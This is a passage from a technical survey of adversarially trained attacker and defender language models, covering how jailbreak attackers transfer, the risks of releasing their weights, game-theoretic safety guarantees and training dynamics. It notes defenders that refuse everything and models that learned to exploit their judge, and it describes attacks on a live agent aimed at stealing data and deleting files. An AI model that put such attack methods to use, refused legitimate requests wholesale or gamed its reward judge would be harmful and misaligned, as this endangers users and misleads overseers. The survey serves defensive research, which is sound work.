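The comparison described earlier tested Bullwinkel and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter attacker, trained against GPT-4.1, on models from Microsoft, Meta and Google. The version that reads the target's replies scored only 2.5 to 9 percentage points lower on HarmBench against these models than against GPT-4.1. The version that sends a single message dropped further, from 79.5% to between 61.0% and 68.5%. An attacker trained against one company's model can therefore work against other companies' models, especially when it can adapt to their replies. However, the three new targets were small open models without the filters that usually surround a commercial product.

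Wallace and colleagues name only OpenAI models as GPT-Red's targets, so its strength against a competitor's model is unknown. They did replay attacks from its training against GPT versions it hadn't trained on. The attacks worked much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. People keep using old models, so even if GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red completely, publishing GPT-Red would endanger anyone whose product still ran on an older model.

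### Harm to a live system

The best evidence that a trained attacker could do real damage is GPT-Red's success against the vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office. Another company, Andon Labs, had built the agent. Wallace and colleagues disclosed the weaknesses, but a malicious user would have kept them secret and used the attack again. New safeguards were being tested in July 2026.

An outside attacker would usually lack the simulation that GPT-Red practised on, but could often buy an account with a commercial agent and practise on that. Little money was at stake in this case, but more would be at stake with an agent that can pay invoices or read a company's files. GPT-Red's training goals included stealing private data and deleting files.

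### What developers have released

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that malicious users can't access its capabilities. However, Wallace and colleagues published a small sample of its attacks, including eight chosen at random, with the responses of GPT-5.6 and an older model.

Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping attack prompts, training records and trained attackers "in controlled settings for authorized testing". Their paper links to the code but not to a trained attacker. However, the starting models and training requests are also public, and the paper gives the main settings, so outsiders have most of what they need to train a similar attacker. Each training run used 16 Nvidia H200 processors for at most 48 hours, which would cost up to about $2,300 at a rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Withholding the weights therefore stops people who lack the skill or patience to run the code,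 but not a determined group with a modest budget.

MAGIC is a similar case. Wen and colleagues list three trained models for download, none of them an attacker. The pages for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version and *MAGIC-Llama3.1-8B-Instruct* identify those two as defenders. But their public code has a setting for training the attacker alone, and the examples that gave the attacker its initial skills are also public.

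Withholding the attacker doesn't seem to reflect a firm policy, because some of the same researchers published an attacker a few months later. *TRACE*, by He, Wen and colleagues, offers a 3-billion-parameter attacker that anyone can download. They report that their method succeeded within five turns an average of 87.1% of the time across three target models. They warn users to test only systems they have permission to test. Their sample program also makes the user paste in each of the target's replies by hand, which slows the process somewhat, though a programmer could quickly automate it.

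People rebuild these systems from published code. *SafeSelfPlay checkpoints*, for example, retrained Self-RedTeam this way and posted the resulting weights, although the original weights were already available.

### When the defender is also the attacker

When the attacker and defender share one model, releasing the defender's weights also releases the attacker's. In *Model Card for Self-RedTeam-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, Liu and colleagues explain how to run their trained model in either role, and they include the attacker's instructions in the download. Users must share their contact details before downloading it, and a disclaimer limits the attacker mode to research. In the sample output, the model turns a blunt statement about exploiting vulnerable people into a request for a story. The sample shows that the released model still takes on the attacker's role, but it doesn't show that the attacks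 work.

The earlier comparison with ABS is some evidence that they do. Self-RedTeam's attacker, which is the same model as its defender, succeeded against the original Qwen models 9% to 18% of the time.

These figures don't show how much of the ability came from co-training. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results show that the original Qwen2.5-7B can write attacks too, although their test used different instructions and a different target. Two inexpensive tests seem not to have been published. One would compare a shared-weight defender with its original model on this task, and the other would check whether such a defender writes attacks when asked in ordinary words, without the instructions it trained on.

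A company that hosts a shared model on its own servers could screen out requests for attacks. It could also train the model to refuse them, but refusal training offers little protection once the weights are public. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single harmful prompt and a few training steps were enough to remove the safety training from many models. Removing it from a separately trained defender should leave an ordinary uncensored model, and in the Qwen example above such a model attacked no better than the original. A shared model would keep whatever attacking skill it had learned in training.

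The need to keep the attacker private is a good reason to separate the weights if the defender will be public, even if gradient conflict turns out to be negligible. However, a separate attacker may be less suited to finding the defender's own weaknesses. Wang and colleagues also stress this advantage of sharing weights.

### The cost to outside checking

Outsiders can't repeat the tests in which GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red if only OpenAI can use GPT-Red. An independent tester with access might find that the judge had missed successful attacks, or that allowing more or fewer attempts changed the result. Gray Swan's tests show that outsiders can still learn a lot by using their own attacks, but those tests don't measure how well GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red.

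Research on co-training already depends on shared weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues could compare their attackers with SEMA because its developers supplied trained versions. Paulus and colleagues used the published Self-RedTeam weights for Qwen and trained their own Llama version from the public code. Without such releases, each group would have to rely on figures its rivals had measured under different conditions.

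Small laboratories also can't afford to train an equal of GPT-Red. OpenAI used over 700,000 processor-hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on a related task, an automated search for jailbreaks that work across many requests, according to its system card for GPT-5.6. An H200 has roughly three times the peak speed of an A100, so a full AdvGame training run comes to about 2,400 hours on the same scale, nearly 300 times less. A small laboratory can train a small attacker, but it can't learn from that how its product would withstand a much stronger one.

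Secrecy also doesn't stop others from finding the same attacks independently, as happened with the fake chain-of-thought attack. Developers who can't train against GPT-Red may therefore face some of its methods without having had the chance to prepare.

The case for withholding is strongest for an attacker like GPT-Red, which seems to have no public equal and works against models still in use. It is much weaker for a 7-billion-parameter attacker that does no better than published search methods. Withholding such an attacker adds little protection, and the loss to research may well outweigh it.

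### Middle courses

Developers can let vetted outsiders test the defender with their own attacks, without sharing the trained attacker. OpenAI works with external testers this way, but it chooses the testers, decides which models they can use and sets the format of their reports. The company therefore still controls what gets checked.

OpenAI could also let vetted outsiders use the attacker, GPT-Red. In software security, it already gives approved researchers more detailed help with attack techniques than it gives the public. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, can plan an attack on a vulnerable system and then launch a simulated attack to confirm that the plan works. OpenAI also plans to reserve GPT-5.6's most sensitive cybersecurity abilities for "trusted defenders".

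A hosted service would let customers test their systems without receiving the attacker's weights. OpenAI's *Red teaming* documentation describes a service that accepts only code and other assets that the user owns or has express permission to test. A small laboratory could use a similar service to measure its own model against a strong attacker. But an ownership rule would exclude independent researchers who wanted to check somebody else's product. Customers would also need to see the successful attacks to fix their systems, and some of those attacks would work on other systems.

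The lightest restriction is a contact form that people must fill in before downloading the weights. Lei (2025), in *The Safety Mirage*, used one to release an attacker trained by reinforcement learning at Tsinghua University, and Liu and colleagues used one for Self-RedTeam. A form records who downloaded the weights but can't stop that person from passing them on.

Developers can also publish attacks without releasing the attacker. Others can then replay the attacks against their own models as a useful first check. Replaying them can't test how a model would fare against an attacker that adapts to it, and training on them has the same weaknesses as training on any fixed list.

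Some attack data could also help someone train a new attacker. MAGIC's public collection, which Wen and colleagues made to teach their attacker, includes thousands of disguised harmful requests with the reasoning behind each disguise. The attacks alone would probably be less useful for training, but someone could still train a model to imitate them.

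## What an equilibrium would guarantee

Developers who train an attacker and a defender together hope the defender will also resist attackers it has not encountered. The main theoretical support is a game-theoretic result that, under certain assumptions, a defender at equilibrium gives no unsafe replies. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for Self-RedTeam, and Wen and colleagues prove a stronger one for MAGIC. Real training only partly meets the assumptions of these theorems.

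### A game with two channels

Suppose an attacker can reach an assistant by email or through a web page, and the defender can guard only one of these channels at a time. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the probability that the attack succeeds:

| | Attack by email | Attack by web |
|---|---|---|
| Guard email | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Guard web | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent policy. If the defender always guards email, the attacker's best response is to use the web, which works 60% of the time. If the defender always guards the web, the best response is to use email, which works 90% of the time. These success rates are the worst cases for the two pure defences, which always make the same choice.

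The defender can do better by choosing at random. If it guards email with probability $q$, the two attacks succeed with probabilities

$$\text{email: } 0.1q + 0.9(1-q) = 0.9 - 0.8q, \qquad \text{web: } 0.6q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.5q.$$

Raising $q$ makes email attacks less successful and web attacks more successful. The worst-case success rate is therefore lowest when both attacks are equally successful, at $q = 8/13$. Either attack then succeeds with probability $5.3/13$, or about 0.41.

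The attacker can do the same calculation. If it uses email with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $0.6 - 0.5p$ when the defender guards email and $0.1 + 0.8p$ when the defender guards the web. These are equal when $p = 5/13$, and the attacker's chance of success is again about 0.41. Email is the easier target when unguarded, but the attacker uses it less often than the web because the defender guards it more often.

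The defender can hold the attack success rate to at most 0.41, and the attacker can guarantee at least 0.41, so the minimax value of the game is 0.41. The two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its mixture alone. An equilibrium needn't be safe, though, since about four in ten attacks still succeed in this one.

### Exploitability

*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines a player's exploitability as the payoff of the opponent's best response minus the opponent's payoff at equilibrium. A defender that always guards email has an exploitability of 0.60 − 0.41 = 0.19, and one that always guards the web has an exploitability of 0.49. A defender that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin gives the attacker at most 0.50, so its exploitability is 0.09.

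Other papers score both players together. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) takes the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching to a best response, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) takes the average. Both measures are zero only at an equilibrium. The second paper also warns that tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle agents. For example, an attacker that only sends email succeeds 10% of the time against a defender that always guards email, but the best attack against that defender succeeds 60% of the time.

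Nobody can calculate the exact best response in a very large game. According to *Approximate exploitability* (2020), the calculation is barely feasible for a form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already has $10^{15}$ possible three-token prompts. The paper instead proposes freezing the agent and training an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might exploit the agent further. The amount of training the opponent needs to find a weakness also indicates how hard that weakness is to exploit.

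### Two safety theorems

A language model has two advantages over the guard in the example. It reads the attack before it responds, and it can refuse.

In the game that Liu and colleagues analyse, an unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a safe reply earns between 0 and 1, and a refusal earns 0 because it is safe but not useful. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. Under the theorem, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe at any Nash equilibrium.

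The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender's reply to some prompt is unsafe. An attacker could send only that prompt, leaving the defender with −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender also gets −1 at equilibrium. But the defender could raise its payoff to 0 by refusing every prompt, so the pair is not at an equilibrium.

Wen and colleagues use a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They count a reply as safe if its reward is at least 0, and their Theorem 3.2 assumes that every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal. The theorem concludes that every reply the defender might give at equilibrium is safe, because the defender gives only replies with the highest available reward for each prompt,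 and the fallback ensures that this reward is at least 0.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium directly constrains the defender only on prompts the attacker sends. Self-RedTeam's theorem covers other prompts indirectly, because the attacker would switch to any prompt that earned it a higher reward. Wen and colleagues accept that this argument covers every prompt, but point out that when the defender's replies are random, it guarantees safety only on average.

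Suppose the attacker always sends prompt A, for which the defender's best reply earns the defender 0.2. The best reply to prompt B would earn it 1, but the defender would give that reply only 70% of the time and reply unsafely the other 30%, for an average of 0.4. The attacker has no reason to switch to B, since the defender would earn more there, and the defender gains nothing by improving its replies to a prompt it never receives. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though some replies to B would be unsafe. Subgame perfection rules it out, and the problem also disappears if the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

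### How well the assumptions hold

The guarantee depends heavily on the defender having a safe fallback. The guard in the two-channel game doesn't have one, so 41% of attacks succeed even at equilibrium. A chatbot can usually refuse safely, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state. A refusal can also come too late if earlier replies have given away most of what the attacker wanted.

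The judge must also be accurate, because these theorems define a safe reply as one that the judge scores as safe. If the judge gives its highest score to a harmful reply, a best-responding defender will give that reply. The reward weights matter too. MAGIC adds 1 point for a harmless reply and subtracts 1 for a harmful one, then adds 0.5 if the defender was right to refuse or answer and subtracts 0.5 if it was wrong, so every reply judged harmful scores below zero. If the weights were reversed, a harmful answer to a harmless request would score −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and count as safe.

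As with the watchman, high average accuracy isn't enough. La Malfa and colleagues give the extreme case of a monitor that labels every conversation as safe. If 1% of test conversations are dangerous, the monitor is right 99% of the time, but an attacker who aims for the dangerous ones succeeds every time.

For an equilibrium to guarantee security, the attacker must be able to express every attack that matters. Liu and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the attacker policies the game allows. Paulus and colleagues keep their attacker close to readable text and suggest separate filters for nonsense strings, so an equilibrium of their game would guarantee nothing about those strings. MAGIC's theorem avoids this limit by requiring a best response to every prompt, but in training the defender learns only from the prompts it receives.

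The guarantee also requires training to reach the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee this, and Wen and colleagues call an exact solution generally intractable for large language models. Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a single equilibrium, but only if each policy is a table with a separate entry for every text. In a neural network, changing the reply to one prompt can change the replies to others. Even in the two-channel game, agents that keep switching to their best responses cycle through the same strategies.

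In *Adversarial Policies*, newly trained attackers beat the self-play agents described earlier. Each agent and its self-play opponent therefore can't have been at an equilibrium of the whole game, because the opponent could have gained by switching to the new attacker's policy.

Liu and colleagues take their defender's rate of harmless replies, which settled near 100% in training, as a sign that training was heading towards the safe region. But that rate measures success against the attacker it trained against, and attacks from other sources still often worked. At least one of the assumptions must therefore have failed.

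### The penalty for drifting

The penalty that keeps a model close to its original version also changes the equilibrium. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for the defender has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $R$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. It never gives zero probability to a reply that the original model might have written.

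Paulus and colleagues set the penalty to $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose the original model has two replies to a prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and is equally likely to give either. If the judge prefers the safe reply 75% of the time, the optimal defender gives the unsafe one about 0.002% of the time. If the judge prefers the safe reply only 55% of the time, the figure rises to 12%. The remaining risk therefore depends mostly on how reliably the judge tells the two replies apart. MAGIC's listed settings set the penalty to zero, which fits its theorem better but removes a restraint on how far the models drift.

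### Refusing everything

Even a perfect equilibrium may be useless. La Malfa and colleagues consider a game with only harmful goals, in which the defender gets −1 if the conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise. They assume that refusing at every turn is always safe. A defender that refuses everything then gets 0, the highest possible score, whatever the attacker does, so it forms a Nash equilibrium with every possible attacker. The guard could likewise refuse everything by shutting down both email and the web.

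This extends a result from *The Attacker in the Mirror* to longer conversations. Measuring exploitability can't reveal the problem, because a defender that refuses everything has an exploitability of zero.

### Rewarding harmless tasks

The usual way to keep the defender from refusing everything is to reward it for answering harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues make half of each defender batch harmless and give safety and helpfulness equal weight. The share of harmless requests has to be fixed, because an attacker that could choose it would avoid requests that let the defender earn a high reward, and refusing everything could become an equilibrium again.

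This repair penalizes refusal, so the result depends on the size of the penalty. In the two-channel game, suppose shutting both channels is as bad for the defender as a probability $c$ of a successful attack. Staying open gives an expected loss of 0.41 at equilibrium, so the defender shuts both channels if $c$ is below 0.41, and otherwise stays open and accepts the attacks.

MAGIC's rewards imply a similar threshold. Suppose the defender can't tell apart a group of requests, of which a share $h$ are harmful, and that answering a harmful one would do harm. Answering earns 1.5 for a harmless request and −1.5 for a harmful one, while refusing earns 0.5 and 1.5. Answering the whole group is better on average when

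$$1.5(1-h) - 1.5h > 0.5(1-h) + 1.5h,$$

which means $h < 0.25$. The defender would therefore answer every request in the group even if one in five were harmful.

### Making safety a constraint

La Malfa and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't allow this trade. They first restrict the choice to $Z$, the set of defenders that never fail against any attacker, and then look for the most useful one:

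$$\max_{D \in Z} \; \min_{k} \; U(D,k).$$

Here $k$ is one of the harmless purposes a user might have, and $U(D,k)$ is how useful defender $D$'s conversations are, on average, for that purpose. Each defender's score in the formula is its usefulness for the purpose it serves worst.

They prove that a defender with an exact "watchman", the running safety record described earlier, solves this problem under further assumptions. One is that a conversation's usefulness is the sum of the usefulness of its turns. Another is that whenever a harmless conversation looks risky, an attacker could create one that looks the same but would cause harm if the defender answered.

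If defenders are judged by the purpose they serve worst, a single harmless purpose that no perfectly safe defender can help with reduces the best possible score to zero. Refusing everything is then as good as any other policy. La Malfa and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every answer a harmless user needs is safe to give.

Finding a defender that never fails may also take a lot of data. Suppose there are 20 possible pieces of information, and one unknown combination of three, out of 1,140, is harmful. A monitor learns from 20 labelled conversations with at most five pieces each, and must be certain to flag the harmful combination. La Malfa and colleagues' bound implies that it would have to wrongly flag about 65% of the combinations on average. The bound falls to zero at 57 conversations, so this small case is manageable, but the problem grows quickly as harmful combinations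 get larger.

In the experiments, the defenders were trained with ordinary rewards, and the constraint was not enforced. On WildJailbreak, the trained Gemma defender still failed against 36% of attacks and refused 10.6% of harmless requests.

### Whether the game should be zero-sum

Self-RedTeam's proof needs a zero-sum game because it relies on the attacker switching to any prompt that makes the defender fail. As described earlier, Paulus and colleagues object that such an attacker can also win by making the defender produce gibberish. Suppose one kind of attack gets a harmful answer 5% of the time and another gets gibberish 60% of the time. If both count equally as failures, the attacker will learn to elicit gibberish, and the defender will get little practice against the more dangerous attack. AdvGame avoids this by rewarding the attacker only for wrongful compliance or deflection.

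Paulus and colleagues argue that training won't get close to an exact equilibrium because causing gibberish is too easy. This objection is about how training proceeds. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the defender would resist both attacks at an exact equilibrium.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues argue that zero-sum rewards stabilize self-play and prevent degenerate solutions in which both agents' rewards rise together. AdvGame could in principle have this problem, since a reply that partly complies and partly deflects might score fairly well for both agents. But zero-sum rewards don't prevent every degenerate solution. In Wang and colleagues' game, all the goals are harmful and a refusal earns the maximum reward, so refusing everything is an equilibrium.

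Giving up the zero-sum game also need not weaken the theoretical guarantee. MAGIC's proof uses only the defender's rewards, so its conclusion holds whatever the attacker is rewarded for, as long as the defender gives a best response to every prompt. In practice, however, the defender gets little training against failures that the attacker has no incentive to cause.

The published experiments don't settle the dispute. Paulus and colleagues vary the optimizer, the judge and whether the attacker learns, but they don't report a run that changes only the attacker's reward. Their version closest to Self-RedTeam changes both the rewards and whether the weights are separate. A direct test would train AdvGame twice, once with its usual attacker reward and once with the negative of the defender's reward, and then attack both defenders with methods that neither encountered in training.

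## How the arms race unfolds in training

An equilibrium protects a defender only if training reaches it, and simple training rules may never reach it. The two-channel game, in which the defender can guard either email or the web, shows why.

### Chasing the last opponent

Suppose each side always switches to its best response to the other's latest choice. The defender guards email, so the attacker moves to the web and succeeds 60% of the time. The defender then guards the web, which cuts the attacker's success rate to 10%. The attacker moves back to email and succeeds 90% of the time. The defender guards email again, and the cycle repeats forever.

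Measuring the defender right after its own update gives 0.1 every time. That is correct for the current attacker, but the defender's worst case is 0.9 if it has just moved to the web and 0.6 if it has just moved to email.

The cycle is easy to spot in a cross-play table, which gives the result of every saved attacker against every saved defender:

| | Defender 1 (guards email) | Defender 2 (guards web) | Defender 3 (guards email) |
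|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 (web) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Attacker 2 (email) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attacker 3 (web) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Defender 2 could stop Attacker 1, but Defender 3 no longer can.

A language model could avoid this cycle by learning to resist both kinds of attack, since it reads each message before replying. It can still cycle if learning to resist new attacks makes it forget how to resist old ones.

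### Averaging over past opponents

One remedy is to respond to everything the opponent has done so far. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, does this. If the attacker has used email in three of ten rounds, the defender plays its best response to an attacker that uses email 30% of the time.

Suppose both sides start with email. The defender has guarded email 43% of the time after 7 rounds, 50% after 30 and 70% after 120. A defender that chose at random in those proportions would have a worst case of about 0.56, 0.50 and 0.45, respectively. These are three peaks in a worst case that rises and falls during training, but the swings shrink as it approaches the equilibrium value of 0.41.

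However, only the average across the defender's versions improves. The final version still guards one channel, so a developer who releases it gets no benefit. Averaging the weights of all the saved versions doesn't solve this, because the resulting network won't generally behave like a random choice among them.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents policy-space response oracles, a method that keeps a growing set of policies for each side. Each round trains a new policy against a mixture of the opponent's stored policies, adds it to the set, and simulates the new pairings to extend a table of results. Training against only the latest opponent is the special case in which the mixture contains just the newest policy. In the two-channel game, once each set contains both choices, solving the table gives the equilibrium at once. The method takes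 a lot of compute with large models, since 20 versions on each side make 400 pairings. The finished defence may also be a mixture of several models.

Learning more gradually doesn't necessarily stop the cycling. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies zero-sum games in which both sides use regularized learning, which smooths their responses to past results. Almost every path of the two sides' strategies returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, whichever form of smoothing each side uses.

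A permanent penalty for drifting from the original model changes the game itself. Paulus and colleagues build on Nash-MD, an algorithm in which a model plays against a blend of its latest policy and the original one. In a simplified setting where policies are tables, the latest policy provably converges to an equilibrium without averaging over the whole history. But that proof covers a symmetric game between two versions of a model, so it doesn't carry over directly to an attacker and a defender.

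### Four possible outcomes

Cycling is a familiar problem in competitive coevolution, which improves two populations of programs by having them compete. According to *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), a prolonged arms race with overall progress is only one possible outcome, and earlier experiments had not demonstrated it. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists several failures, including cycling, forgetting how to beat an old opponent, and "disengagement", in which the opponent is too weak or too strong to learn from.

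For an attacker and a defender, the main outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | Training curves | Cross-play table |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting improvement | Rewards may fluctuate or stay level, because both sides are improving | Later defenders resist old attackers better, and later attackers do better against old defenders |
| Cycling with forgetting | Rewards rise and fall | Later defenders lose to attackers that earlier defenders resisted |
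| One side wins outright | One reward stays near its maximum and the other near its minimum | The loser's later versions do no better than its earlier ones |
| Stalemate | Both rewards level off at middling values | Later versions on each side perform much like one another |

The curves alone don't show whether the agents are making lasting improvements or cycling. A stalemate is even harder to recognize, because it can look like an equilibrium in both the curves and the table. The best check is the exploitability test described earlier, which trains a new attacker against the frozen defender.

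Reward curves can also look better when the defender is easier to attack. Paulus and colleagues replaced their usual judge, which compares two replies, with one that scores each reply separately. The rewards for both agents looked better, but the attack success rate (ASR) against the defender on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. They suspect the models had learned to exploit the judge.

According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), disengagement is more likely when the task favours one side. Language-model training has this bias at the start, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. Suppose the attacker makes four attempts at each request, and each succeeds with probability $p$. With pass-or-fail rewards, the chance of getting the mix of successes and failures that it needs to learn from is

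$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4.$$

The chance that a group of four attempts includes both a success and a failure is 88% when half of all attempts succeed, 34% when one in ten does, and 4% when one in a hundred does. An attacker that falls behind therefore gets less reward and has less to learn from. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes the extreme case, in which one side is so superior that neither can learn from competing.

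The defender can run into the same problem. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on plain harmful requests, most of which it already refused, and on an attacker's successful rewrites, which it complied with. Its replies to any one request therefore mostly got similar scores. Reinforcement learning still raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from zero to 48%. To make the refusals more consistent, *CHASE* then sampled many replies, kept the best refusals and fine-tuned the model on them.

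### What the stabilizers prevent

Alternating updates give each agent a fixed target while it learns. Bullwinkel and colleagues alternate every 10 steps in AdvGRPO, and Wen and colleagues every 15 in MAGIC. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses unequal turns, with two attacker updates for each defender update.

Training the agents in alternating turns doesn't prevent cycling, since the two-channel cycle consists of alternating updates. Very long turns could make cycling worse, because each agent would have time to specialize against a single frozen opponent. Shorter turns limit this specialization, but each agent's opponent then changes more often.

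AdvGRPO and MAGIC both pre-train the attacker, which helps to prevent the defender from winning outright at the start. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025), which trains models that handle images as well as text, instead gives the attacker a weaker opponent at first. For the first few steps, the attacker faces the original model as it was before any defensive training, so the attacker earns rewards more often.

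AdvGame uses slow-moving averaged copies of the models to write the training text, which keeps one abrupt update from changing the whole contest. Paulus and colleagues also keep these copies as the final models. They set the decay rate to 0.95, which would normally mean that each average keeps 95% of its old value at every step and reflects roughly the last 20 steps. Their formula instead gives the 95% weight to the new model, so the average would hardly lag. The usual meaning seems more likely, because removing the averages raised the attack success rate from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak.

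Averaging doesn't always help, though. In AdvGame-GRPO, the variant with a different optimizer, using averaged copies raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6%. Unlike AdvGame's main optimizer, GRPO seems to need text generated by the current version of the model.

Stopping when the attacker's reward levels off saves computing power and gives the models less time to find flaws in the judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues train until both rewards settle, while checking that the defender stays helpful on harmless requests. But the attacker's reward also levels off when the attacker has stopped learning, so this is weak evidence that the defender needs no more training.

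The developer's choice of which saved defender to keep also matters. In the two-channel game, Defenders 2 and 3 both score 0.1 right after their updates, but their worst scores in the cross-play table are 0.9 and 0.6. Choosing the defender whose worst score against all the saved attackers is lowest would select one that guards email, and would take little extra work.

### AdvGRPO's results

Bullwinkel and colleagues show training curves for a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a 7-billion-parameter defender. The pre-trained attacker starts with high rewards, which fall as the defender learns to give safer replies. Both agents' rewards fluctuate until they settle after about 500 steps. Several of the outcomes above could produce this pattern, so tests on other attacks are more informative than the curves.

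The defender improved on all of those tests, though unevenly. Training against the larger attacker cut ASR from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest. On the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks (DAN), it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker had narrowed to a few kinds of attack, which left the defender unprepared for the DAN jailbreaks. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, barely changed, going from 73.5% to 73.3%.

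Differences between tests explain almost all of the advantage over AdvGame that Bullwinkel and colleagues also report in compliance with XSTest's harmless requests, 95.6% against 81.2% when both used a 7-billion-parameter attacker. They copied the AdvGame figure from Paulus and colleagues, who measured only 82.4% for the original Qwen model. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured 95.6% for the original model, so neither defender lost much relative to its starting point.

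To find out which parts of the method matter, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed one at a time and trained each version three times. The figures are ASRs in percent, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Attacker not pre-trained | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
| Swap every step instead of every 10 | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
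| Rewards added before normalizing | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |

The last row concerns the separate scores that make up an agent's reward, such as how well an attack worked and how faithful it was to the original request. The full method puts these scores on a common scale before adding them, so that no single score dominates the total.

The full method has the lowest average on all three tests, but many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. Without pre-training, the average on WildJailbreak is 10 points higher, which could be chance with only three runs per version. The spread also roughly tripled, which is more suggestive because it would be expected if a weak attacker recovers in some runs and not in others. There is little sign that swapping every 10 steps beats swapping every step. Both versions alternate, so the experiment doesn't test alternating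 updates against simultaneous ones. All these runs ended at 300 steps, well before the rewards settled in the longer run.

### Comparing saved versions

Wen and colleagues made a cross-play heatmap for MAGIC by testing attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, using 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacker improved steadily at first, while the defender adapted quickly. Later, improving the attacker became harder, and the results stabilized. They interpret this as the game reaching an equilibrium.

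It could also be a stalemate, and another of their experiments gives some reason to think so. A trained MAGIC attacker and an untrained Qwen model each rewrote 600 harmful requests once. Against the original Qwen2.5-7B, training raised the success rate from 37.3% to 58.0%, and it also helped against models from Meta, Mistral and Google. Against MAGIC's own defender, the untrained attacker succeeded 10.5% of the time and the trained one 9.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The defender had learned to resist the attacker it trained with, and the attacker had not learned to overcome that resistance.

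In the checkpoint comparison for GPT-Red, later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones, whichever defender they faced. This is stronger evidence that an attacker's improvement lasted.

Markasserithodi and colleagues found similar evidence for a defender. They ran three rounds of attack and defence and tested each defender with five attack methods not used in its training. They scored a refusal as 0 and other replies up to 1, depending on how convincing and specific the harmful content was. The average score fell from 0.479 for the original model to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115, so each round helped less than the one before. They report detailed over-refusal results for the first round's defender, which answered only 44.4% of XSTest's harmless requests. Some of the later gains might therefore come from refusing even more requests.

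The share of attacks that avoid a refusal can be a misleading measure of the attacker's success. That share rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, but the replies the attacker obtained became much less convincing and specific, and its average score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. This may be partly because training rewarded the defender for steering users towards safe information, and the judge may not count all such replies as refusals.

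### Does a learning attacker beat a frozen one?

AdvGame compares its usual attacker with a "fixed" one that learned to write in the correct format but not to attack better. Training against the usual attacker produced the safer defender, with an attack success rate of 8.5% on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.6% for the defender trained against the fixed attacker. The rates were 10.3% and 15.0% on DAN, and nearly equal on HarmBench, at 4.7% and 5.1%. The defenders were about equally capable on general tests, but the paper doesn't report how often the one trained against the fixed attacker answered harmless requests.

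The original model's ASR on WildJailbreak was 69.6%, so training against the fixed attacker achieved 53 of the 61 points of improvement. It also worked far better than training against a learning attacker without averaged copies, which left the ASR at 49.5%. A learning attacker can therefore be worse than a fixed one if training is unstable.

MAGIC's results seem to suggest the opposite. Wen and colleagues froze the attacker after its initial fine-tuning and trained only the defender. All figures are percentages, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

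| Defender and attacker | WildJailbreak ASR | WildJailbreak compliance | XSTest compliance | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, learning attacker | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, frozen attacker | 2.8 | 68.0 | 74.4 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, learning attacker | 28.1 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 24.1 |

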